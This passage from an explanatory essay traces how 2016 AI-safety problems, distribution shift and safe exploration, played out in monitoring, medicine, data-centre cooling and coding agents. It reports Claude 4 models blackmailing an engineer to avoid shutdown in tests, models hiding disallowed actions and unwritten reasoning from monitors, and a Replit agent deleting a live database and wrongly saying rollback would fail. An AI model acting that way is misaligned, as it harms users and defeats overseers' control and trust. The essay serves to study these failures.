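When only the mix of patients has changed, the developer can estimate the new error rate without waiting for new diagnoses. The developer gives each patient in the old test data an importance weight, *w*(*x*) = *p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*), which is how common such patients are now relative to then.

| Patients | Share in old data | Share now | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
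| Younger | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 5% |
| Older | 10% | 60% | 6 | 30% |

In a test on 1,000 patients from the old mix, the model would typically make 45 mistakes on the 900 younger patients and 30 on the 100 older ones. Weighting the mistakes gives (45 × 0.44 + 30 × 6) / 1,000, or 20%, which is the correct error rate for the new mix. The developer can also use the weights to retrain the model, so that a mistake on an older patient counts for more.

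The weighted estimate is less reliable because 100 older patients now supply 60% of it. If the model had by chance got 35 of them wrong instead of 30, the ordinary error rate would rise by half a percentage point, but the weighted one would rise by three points, to 23%. The 1,000 weighted patients give an estimate only about as precise as 265 unweighted ones would. This figure comes from a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

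The problem gets worse as the two distributions move apart. If one patient in 1,000 had been older in the old data, the weight would be 600, and that patient's diagnosis would move the estimate by 60 points. If none had been older, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of such estimates is very large or even infinite unless *p*₀ and *p*\* are close together. The developer can at least anticipate the problem when there are only two age groups, but with images or long medical records, the ratio of the two distributions is itself hard to estimate.

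They had another objection, which I think is the more serious one for safety.

The method depends on *p*(*y*|*x*) staying the same, and nobody can check this without new labels. If a new strain arrives along with the older patients, the weighted estimate will still be 20%, and nothing in the calculation will show that it is wrong.

Amodei and colleagues hoped for methods that could estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled examples under weaker assumptions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting performance under shift, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruption of images, but not for the full range found in real data.

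### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection is a more modest goal than estimating an error rate. The detector checks whether each input is too unlike the training data for the model to handle.

An obvious place to look is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score *z* for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

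If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture a score of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the softmax probability of "cat" is 95%. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns a modest difference between them into near-certainty. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier has to divide them between "cat" and "dog" even if the picture shows an aeroplane.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how misleading these probabilities can be. Their handwritten-digit classifier assigned its predictions on random noise an average confidence of 91%. They cited the 2016 problem list and wrote that knowing when a model is wrong is a great concern of AI safety. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution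 detection".

They also found that confidence on unfamiliar inputs, even when high, tends to be lower than confidence on familiar ones. Their detector therefore flags an input if the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. To score the detector without choosing a threshold, they used the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

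For a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the detector scored 95% at picking out photographs of scenes from another collection. It did much worse when the differences were subtle. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it scored 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which read more like newspapers. The model's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

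Many later detectors use the network's internal representation of an input. The layer before the final scores represents each input as a long list of numbers, called features, and a detector can measure how far these are from the features of the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also tested a harder version of the task, in which the detector must reject new kinds of object but accept familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Users often need this in practice, since a detector that rejected every cat photographed in bad light would be a nuisance, but all the methods struggled with it.

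### What the detectors detect

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scoring rules won't fix this. Training rewards a classifier only for learning what separates its own classes. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favours one of its labels, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may have low confidence on a blurry picture of a cat, even though cats are in its training data, and may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog.

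In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped, and a detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In larger models, using only the most relevant features improved the distance measure by more than ten points on average. But the relevant features were different for each unfamiliar dataset, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

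Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found a similar problem in how researchers measure progress. Some detectors are fitted to examples of unfamiliar data and then scored on other examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang instead scored them on datasets left out of the fitting entirely. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a detector fitted to the network's features had an AUROC of 94.5% under the usual procedure but 74.7% on a dataset it had not seen. That was worse than the 80.8% from a simple score with no fitting, because the detector had learned to recognise a particular dataset. On ImageNet the fitted detector kept a small advantage over the simple score, 91.7% against 89.1%, though its AUROC under the usual procedure was 98.9%. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset caused no such inflation.

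The hardest current test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation pictures that don't belong to any of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". When each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, every combination of model and detector wrongly accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar ones. Among conventional classifiers, the lowest rate was 64.4%.

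People found the task hard too. The team started with 2,597 pictures that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class. Trained annotators, using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model, decided that 962 of them did belong to a class, and could not decide about another 980. So the task is hard partly because the boundary of the training distribution is vague.

None of these detectors would have helped the hospital much. One in ten patients in its old data was older, so a 75-year-old is an ordinary input. The share of older patients has changed, and nobody can see that by examining one patient at a time.

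### The monitoring loop

Drift monitoring looks at many inputs together. Engineers track statistics of a deployed model's inputs and outputs and compare them with a reference period, usually the training data or the first weeks of use. A common statistic is the population stability index, which lenders used to check their credit-scoring models long before 2016. It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's share in the reference data, *p*ᵢ, with its current share, *q*ᵢ:

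PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

For the hospital, younger patients contribute (0.4 − 0.9) × ln(0.4/0.9), or 0.41, and older patients contribute (0.6 − 0.1) × ln(0.6/0.1), or 0.90, for a total of about 1.3. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means the change is large enough to require action. The hospital's total is far above that second threshold.

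The alarm starts a sequence of ordinary engineering work:

1. The system logs every input and prediction, with the version of the model that made it.
2. A scheduled job compares recent inputs with the reference data. At the hospital it would not need many patients. Among the first 20 it would expect about two older ones and find about 12.
3. If the index passes the threshold, the system alerts whoever is responsible for the model.
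4. That person looks for a cause, such as a new clinic or a software update that changed a unit of measurement, and asks doctors to confirm the diagnoses of a sample of recent patients.
5. If the error rate has risen, the team retrains the model with more older patients and compares the new version with the old one on recent cases.
6. If the new version does worse once it is in use, the team rolls back to the old one.

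Rolling back works well when the team caused the problem itself, for instance with a bad update. It doesn't help with the geriatric clinic, because every earlier version of the model learned from the same few older patients. Until the new version is ready, the hospital could send older patients' cases to a doctor, which is the cautious response Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer drift monitoring with their cloud services. Their customers include shops that forecast sales and banks that look for fraud, which would want a warning when a model becomes less accurate as its data changes, even if they had no interest in AI safety.

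### When the alarm is silent or late

The index measures how far the inputs have shifted, which is only loosely related to how much harm the shift does. If the model had been wrong about 5% of patients in both groups, its error rate would not have changed, but the index would still be 1.3. A company that monitors 200 inputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every day, should expect two false alarms a day, and its engineers will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

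The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the share of older patients rises only from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.08, which counts as little change, but the error rate rises by a third, from 7.5% to 10%. The index doesn't reach the alarm threshold of 0.25 until about 29% of the patients are older, when the error rate is about 12%.

Under concept shift, the inputs may not change at all. Suppose the new strain raises the error rate for younger patients from 5% to 20% while the mix of patients stays at 90/10. The overall error rate is then 21%, slightly worse than after the takeover of the clinic, but the index is zero, so the shift can be detected only with labels.

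Labels often come late. A bank may need a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays. If the hospital sees 100 patients a week and takes three months to confirm a diagnosis, the model will make about 160 extra mistakes before the hospital confirms the first diagnosis from the new mix of patients. A model can also distort its own labels. When a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, and a model retrained on them may learn to stop giving it.

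### More varied data

Monitoring addresses the second part of the 2016 problem, knowing when a model performs poorly. Training on larger and more varied datasets has been the most effective known way to improve the first part, performing well on new data.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, published by Rohan Taori and colleagues in 2020, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that do better on the ordinary test usually do better on shifted tests too, so the researchers checked whether each model did better on shifted tests than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They called this excess "effective robustness." Techniques that helped with artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, gave little or no effective robustness to natural ones, such as photographs collected at a different time. Training on larger and more diverse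 data helped in several cases, but a large gap remained between accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests.

*Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues, showed in 2021 that when models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, with suitably scaled axes, the models often fall close to a straight line. This held for many kinds of model and for several tasks, including classifying satellite images and identifying wildlife from camera traps. On such tasks, a developer who improves ordinary accuracy can expect a predictable improvement under shift, though models usually still lose accuracy when the data change. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including some artificial corruptions and the task of finding tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals.

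The same year, OpenAI's CLIP scored well above the line. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and could sort pictures into the ImageNet classes without training on ImageNet. On the ordinary test, it matched a conventional network's accuracy of 76.2%. On sketches of the same objects, it got 60.2% right, while the conventional network got 25.2%. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues looked for the cause by separately varying the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training method. They concluded that the diversity of the training pictures explained most of the gain.

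This linear relationship does not always hold, however. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some real datasets, models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. This can happen when a model gains accuracy from a shortcut that is useless elsewhere, such as a hospital's style of slide preparation. They suggested that earlier studies had missed such cases partly because of the models those studies compared.

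More varied training data helps partly by leaving fewer inputs unfamiliar. An accent, for example, is no longer a distribution shift once it is in the training data. The people who collected these datasets mostly wanted more capable models, but the models also became more robust. This approach can't cover every shift, because a hospital can't collect data on a disease that doesn't exist yet.

### A sepsis alarm and a power cut

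Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, used data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to develop a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

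At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. The model found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

Distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan team defined the start of sepsis differently and so were partly measuring different things. The same hospital had a clearer case of shift in April 2020, when it turned the model off. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing too many false alarms. This was concept shift, and clinicians and a hospital committee dealt with it. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients,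 a kind of repair familiar in reliability engineering.

A more recent failure involved driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human that this is right. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

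The cars recognised an unusual situation, behaved cautiously and asked for help, which is much of what Amodei and colleagues had called for. But Waymo had planned for occasional dark traffic lights, not thousands in one afternoon, so the safeguard itself was operating under a distribution shift. Asking a human works best when unusual inputs arrive one at a time, but an event that makes one car's surroundings unusual often affects every other car nearby.

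### Whether trained values hold in new situations

Developers train language models to behave in certain ways, such as being honest and refusing to help with crimes. They can train on only a limited set of examples, and they hope the model will behave equally well in other situations. This is distribution shift again, but the model's values have to carry over instead of its accuracy.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which training in harmless behaviour didn't carry over to a new setting. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models worked as agents inside a company and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been good enough for a chatbot, but Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the lack of training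 with tools was largely responsible for the blackmail.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across three scenarios. The team trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the test, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

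Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of very different data matched the result from some 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no temptation to resist. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

Direct training can thus improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and the developer then loses a useful warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Lee and Kang's detectors similarly did well only on the kind of data used to fit them.

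Examples of good behaviour may also leave open which values a model should learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but showed different values in new situations, because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. Just as a network trained only to separate trucks from cats need not learn what makes a dog different, a model trained only on easy cases may not learn which of two principles to follow when both fit those cases equally well.

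Other evidence is more hopeful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers had already identified these failures and could measure them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't include.

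Lindsey (December 2026), a researcher at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his overall judgement, not a measured rate, but his team investigates such failures.

Drift monitoring is poorly suited to this problem. A model could behave well in a million ordinary conversations and badly in the one where it has the access to do serious damage, and the statistics of its inputs would hardly change. Labels may also be unreliable, because a model might hide what it has done. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.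 A monitor that reads only the model's text may therefore miss more as models improve. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

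## Safe exploration, from constrained learning to sandboxes and staged release

Distribution shift usually comes from outside the model, such as from a new clinic or a new strain of a disease. A reinforcement-learning agent also creates unfamiliar situations for itself, because it learns by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. Researchers, working mostly in simulators, have tried to make this experimenting safe, while companies have mostly restricted where agents can experiment.

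### Why an agent has to experiment

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google compared three versions of a program that learned to control the fans and water valves cooling a server floor. One learned from a week of records from the existing controllers, which had kept conditions so steady that the records barely showed what would happen if a fan ran much faster. Another learned from three hours in which the fans and valves changed at random. The third learned from three hours in which it always chose the settings that looked best so far.

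Each version then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. While temperature and pressure were close to their targets, power and water cost 7% more with the version trained on old records than with the one trained on random changes, even though the old records contained 56 times as much data. They cost 27% more with the version that never experimented. Server load and water temperature differed between the days, but the ranking stayed the same when the team compared periods with similar conditions.

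Random experiments are only acceptable if none of the possible actions is very bad. One of the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested in their grid worlds began by choosing every move at random, and reduced the random share to 1% over 900,000 moves. A simulated robot that falls into the water goes back to the start, but a real one would break the first time. If each random action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 random actions and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent that explores more systematically, by following one plan for many steps, could do more damage than one that acts at random.

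### Six routes from 2016

Amodei and colleagues thought an agent could often avoid the worst dangers with very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can read a book about them instead of buying a tiger. Their paper listed six ways to build this kind of judgment into a learning system.

One approach is to change the agent's objective. An ordinary agent maximises its average reward. Suppose one action usually earns 10 but loses 500 one time in 100, for an average of 4.9, and another always earns 4. The ordinary agent will choose the first action, while an agent that maximises its worst-case reward will choose the second. But it must first learn that the large loss is possible, which may require exploration.

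An agent can also start from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, and stray only a little from them. Or it can make most of its mistakes in a simulator and explore more cautiously in the real world, where it may still encounter something the simulator left out.

Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely in a region where it could recover from even its worst action. A quadcopter high above the ground is in such a region. Trusted-policy oversight lets the agent take any action that a second controller, which engineers already trust, could recover from. For example, the quadcopter may dive as long as the trusted controller could pull it out in time.

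The remaining route is to have humans approve risky actions. An agent may act too often or too quickly for anyone to check every action, so it has to judge which ones are risky enough to ask about. It also needs something safe to do while it waits.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and these two determine its reward and how likely each next state is. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, *π*. A constrained Markov decision process, a model that predates deep reinforcement learning, adds a second number called a cost, which the agent incurs when it does something unsafe. The goal is then to

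maximise *J*ᵣ(*π*) subject to *J*꜀(*π*) ≤ *d*

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward over one episode, *J*꜀ is the expected total cost, and *d* is a limit that the designer chooses.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a crowded corridor or a slow one around it. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but has a cost of 4, because the robot bumps into four people. The slow route earns 6 and has no cost. The robot may average at most one bump per trip.

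Always taking the fast route would break the limit, but the robot can earn more reward by taking it on some trips than by always taking the slow one. If it takes the fast route with probability *p*, its expected cost is 4*p*, so *p* can be at most 25%. The best policy is therefore to take the fast route on 25% of trips and the slow one on the rest, for an expected reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

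Algorithms usually find such a policy by putting a price on cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, *λ*, and the robot maximises

*J*ᵣ(*π*) − *λ* × (*J*꜀(*π*) − *d*)

For the fast route this comes to 10 − 3*λ*, and for the slow one to 6 + *λ*. When *λ* is 1, both are worth 7, so the robot can mix them. With *λ* below 1 it would always take the fast route, and with *λ* above 1 always the slow one. The multiplier also measures how much expected reward the robot would gain if the limit were raised by one bump. Raising it from one bump to two would allow the fast route on half the trips and increase the expected reward by 1, to 8.

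A designer could set the penalty for collisions by hand, but a small change can have a large effect. In one example, a penalty of 0.9 produces four bumps on every trip, while a penalty of 1.1 produces none. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the advantage of constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

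### What an average allows

The best policy in this example still has four bumps on a quarter of all trips. A limit on average harm would also allow a policy that does no harm on 999 trips and 1,000 units of harm on the next.

The violations are worse during training, because the algorithm still has to find the right penalty for bumps. Suppose the penalty starts at zero and, after each trip, changes by a tenth of the difference between the number of bumps on that trip and the limit. Each fast trip then raises the penalty by 0.3. The robot makes four fast trips, bumping 16 people, before the penalty reaches 1.2 and the slow route becomes the better choice. Each slow trip lowers the penalty by 0.1 until the robot takes the fast route again. It soon settles into one fast trip in every four, which keeps the average number of bumps at the limit.

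Stricter constraints limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold, or the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) requires a limit to hold at every moment of every episode, including the first ones, when the risk is especially high. Its method depends on an existing rule-based controller with a proven record, so it is a version of the trusted-policy route.

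### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which OpenAI released in November 2019, proposed constrained learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, the best-known benchmark for constrained learning, to measure progress. Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, who was also the first author of the 2016 list, wrote the paper and built the benchmark.

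Safety Gym simulates three robots, the most complicated of which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box among dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that the robot can't memorise a path. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 constrained environments. The experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps, on average, per 1,000-step episode.

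The team tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier method that Achiam helped invent. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost over the whole of training |
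|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier brought the robots close to the limit by the end of training, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the reward that unconstrained robots did. Some loss was inevitable, since the unconstrained robots earned part of their reward by driving through hazards. The four-legged robot learned to walk and do its tasks with ordinary PPO, but earned essentially no reward with a multiplier. CPO kept more of the reward but broke the limit in nearly every environment, contradicting earlier results that had favoured it.

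An average limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 still allowed the two simpler robots 250,000 unsafe steps over their 10 million steps of training. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that agents trained with standard algorithms that don't store past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. Safety Gym therefore measures how well an agent learns from accidents, which is of little use for a helicopter that a single crash would destroy.

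Ray and colleagues also answered a more general objection, that whoever writes the cost function may get it wrong just as easily as the reward. They expected rules about what an agent must not do to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a factory robot is building.

Later benchmarks added new kinds of tasks. In 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, which added robots that see only through a camera and tasks for several robots at once, along with 16 algorithms to compare. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents safe-control-gym, which tests methods from control engineering and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. *LC-Opt* (2025) simulates liquid cooling in data centres, where learned controllers already run real equipment.

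### Learned control of data-centre cooling

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. The operators found that carrying out its recommendations took too much work and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the autonomous version. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted settings to the data centre.

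Google listed eight safety mechanisms for its AI cooling system. The system discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the rest against limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system then checks those actions again. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state, and an operator can return the plant to its old rules at any time. Google also gave the system a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Over nine months the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%.

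*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google's system may instead have been predictive control. However, a team that included DeepMind and Google staff later described its own core reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. This was Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, who worked with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. They ran the cooling plant of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their controller made a decision every five minutes:

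1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within 59 hard limits on what it may do.
2. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted energy use and 24 measurements, such as temperatures, that had limits of their own. The more the networks disagreed, the more uncertain the prediction was.
3. It discarded every combination whose predicted measurement, plus a margin for uncertainty, was over the limit. If a temperature had to stay below 10°C, for example, a prediction of 9.7°C with a margin of 0.5°C would fail.
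4. From the rest, it usually chose a combination with low predicted energy use. Occasionally it explored, and then it favoured combinations whose energy use was uncertain.
5. The building's own management system checked the settings and could change them before they reached the equipment.

Uncertainty about energy use therefore made an action more attractive during exploration, while uncertainty about a temperature always counted against the action. According to the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the conventional controller took over if no safe action remained.

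The team ran a three-month test at each site, alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The team could guarantee that it would stay within the 59 limits on actions, but not the 24 limits on measurements, because that depended on correct predictions. In one of the experiments, it stayed within the measurement limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

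The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable but struggled to list all such situations in advance. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action, so the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

Lazic and colleagues ran the boldest experiment because they changed fan and valve settings at random on a working server floor. But each setting could move only within a range known from past data to be safe, and only by a small amount every 30 seconds.

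Other companies have avoided live exploration. Meta (2024) considered it a risk to service and temperature control, so its agent tries actions in a physics-based simulator that starts from real historical conditions. In a pilot that began in one region in 2021, the resulting policy cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% while keeping temperatures within their permitted range. Meta then began to introduce it at other data centres.

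Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, thought accurate simulators were too expensive to build, so they trained their model only on records from existing controllers. They designed it around physical laws to make up for the records' limited coverage. In 2,000 hours of tests at a commercial data centre, it used 14% to 21% less cooling energy and broke no limits. The team compared it with other methods in a small test room with 22 servers, because no violation was acceptable in a commercial data centre. They called it "nearly impossible" to train a policy on a live system, which is a little too strong given Lazic and colleagues' earlier work.

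Most of the field still works in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) still lists safety during exploration as an obstacle. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) adds two safeguards outside the learning objective. If the policy chooses an unsafe action, the system replaces it with the nearest safe one. Engineers also test each candidate policy on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular data centre, before letting it control anything.

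### Shadow running, canaries and rollback

Engineers also limit the harm a new system can do by introducing it in stages. *LC-Opt* sets out such a plan for cooling controllers. A controller first learns in the simulator, where engineers also develop its guardrails, and then must pass tests with physical hardware. Next it runs in shadow mode in a real data centre. It receives live sensor readings and calculates what it would do, but the old controller stays in charge while engineers compare the two controllers' decisions. Finally it takes control of a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

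Shadow running is safe because the new controller can't affect anything, but this also limits what engineers can learn. They can see that the controller would have slowed a fan, but not how warm the servers would have become. The old records in the Google experiment didn't show this kind of effect either. To measure it, engineers eventually have to let the new system act.

Software companies do this with a canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose an online service handles a million requests an hour and normally fails on 0.1% of them, and a fault in a new version raises this to 1%. If 1% of requests go to the new version, it will handle about 1,700 in the first ten minutes and fail on about 17, where the old version would have failed on about two. That difference is enough to trigger an automatic rollback to the old version. If the company had released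 the new version to everyone, about 1,700 requests would have failed in the same ten minutes.

Canary releases are poor at catching rare failures. If the new version handles 10,000 requests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. At full traffic of a million requests an hour, that could still mean 300 failures an hour. Rollback restores only the software, so it can't recall an email the faulty version sent or reverse a payment it made.

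### Agents with access to real systems

Language-model agents that write and run code raise a similar problem. A deployed agent usually isn't exploring in the strict sense, because its parameters stay fixed while it works, but it still takes actions whose consequences it can't fully predict. Companies limit the damage by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, often with copies of files and no network access, where mistakes affect nothing outside. They also use scoped permissions, which give an agent only the access its task requires, such as permission to read a database but not change it. The surrounding software can also require a person to confirm irreversible actions, and backups make more actions reversible.

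In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system.

The agent's later messages described panic and a failure to follow instructions, but text that a model generates after an event is weak evidence of what caused it. The more useful fact is that the freeze left the agent able to change the database. If the freeze had removed that permission, the deletion would have failed whatever the model did.

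The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what went wrong and how to respond better. These are standard responses to a product defect, and none of the announced changes depends on the model learning to be cautious.

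Vanlightly describes a similar mistake a few days later, when Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted a user's files.

Confirmation has the weakness that Amodei and colleagues anticipated. An agent that asks about every command constantly interrupts its user, and a user who has approved 50 harmless commands may not read the next one. A sandbox, which is another form of bounded exploration, reduces the need to ask because the agent can act freely where it can do no harm.

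### Containing exploration or learning to explore

Nearly every route on the 2016 list now has a counterpart in industry, even where the engineers may never have read the list.

| Route in 2016 | Counterpart in practice |
|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Margins for uncertainty in cooling control |
| Demonstrations | Learning from the records of existing controllers |
| Simulation | Digital twins and test environments |
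| Bounded exploration | Operating limits, sandboxes, scoped permissions, canary releases |
| Trusted-policy oversight | Return to the old controller or software version |
| Human approval | Confirmation before irreversible actions |

Reliability engineering seems to have absorbed safe exploration, if the problem is how to keep a system's experiments from doing unacceptable harm. The people working on it want lower energy bills or a dependable coding product, and Replit treated its failure as a defect.

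It looks more like replacement if the problem is how an agent can learn what is dangerous without doing it first. Constrained learning was the main research programme on that question, but the cooling systems used little of it. Luo and colleagues kept its separation of rewards from constraints, but enforced the constraints by filtering individual actions instead of limiting average cost. Zhan and colleagues added fixed-weight penalties for high temperatures to the reward, an approach Ray and colleagues had argued against, and used old records to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour.

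Containment was a sensible choice for these companies, because an operator who already knows the safe temperature range gains nothing by letting an agent discover it. But containment depends on somebody knowing the safe limits, and facility managers struggled to specify them for a cooling plant with 12 settings. A coding agent with access to a company's computers can take far more kinds of action, and many are harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Human approval helps only if the agent or the software around it recognises which actions need approval. The Replit agent was wrong about whether its deletion could be reversed, even after the fact.

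## How standards and law made robustness a requirement

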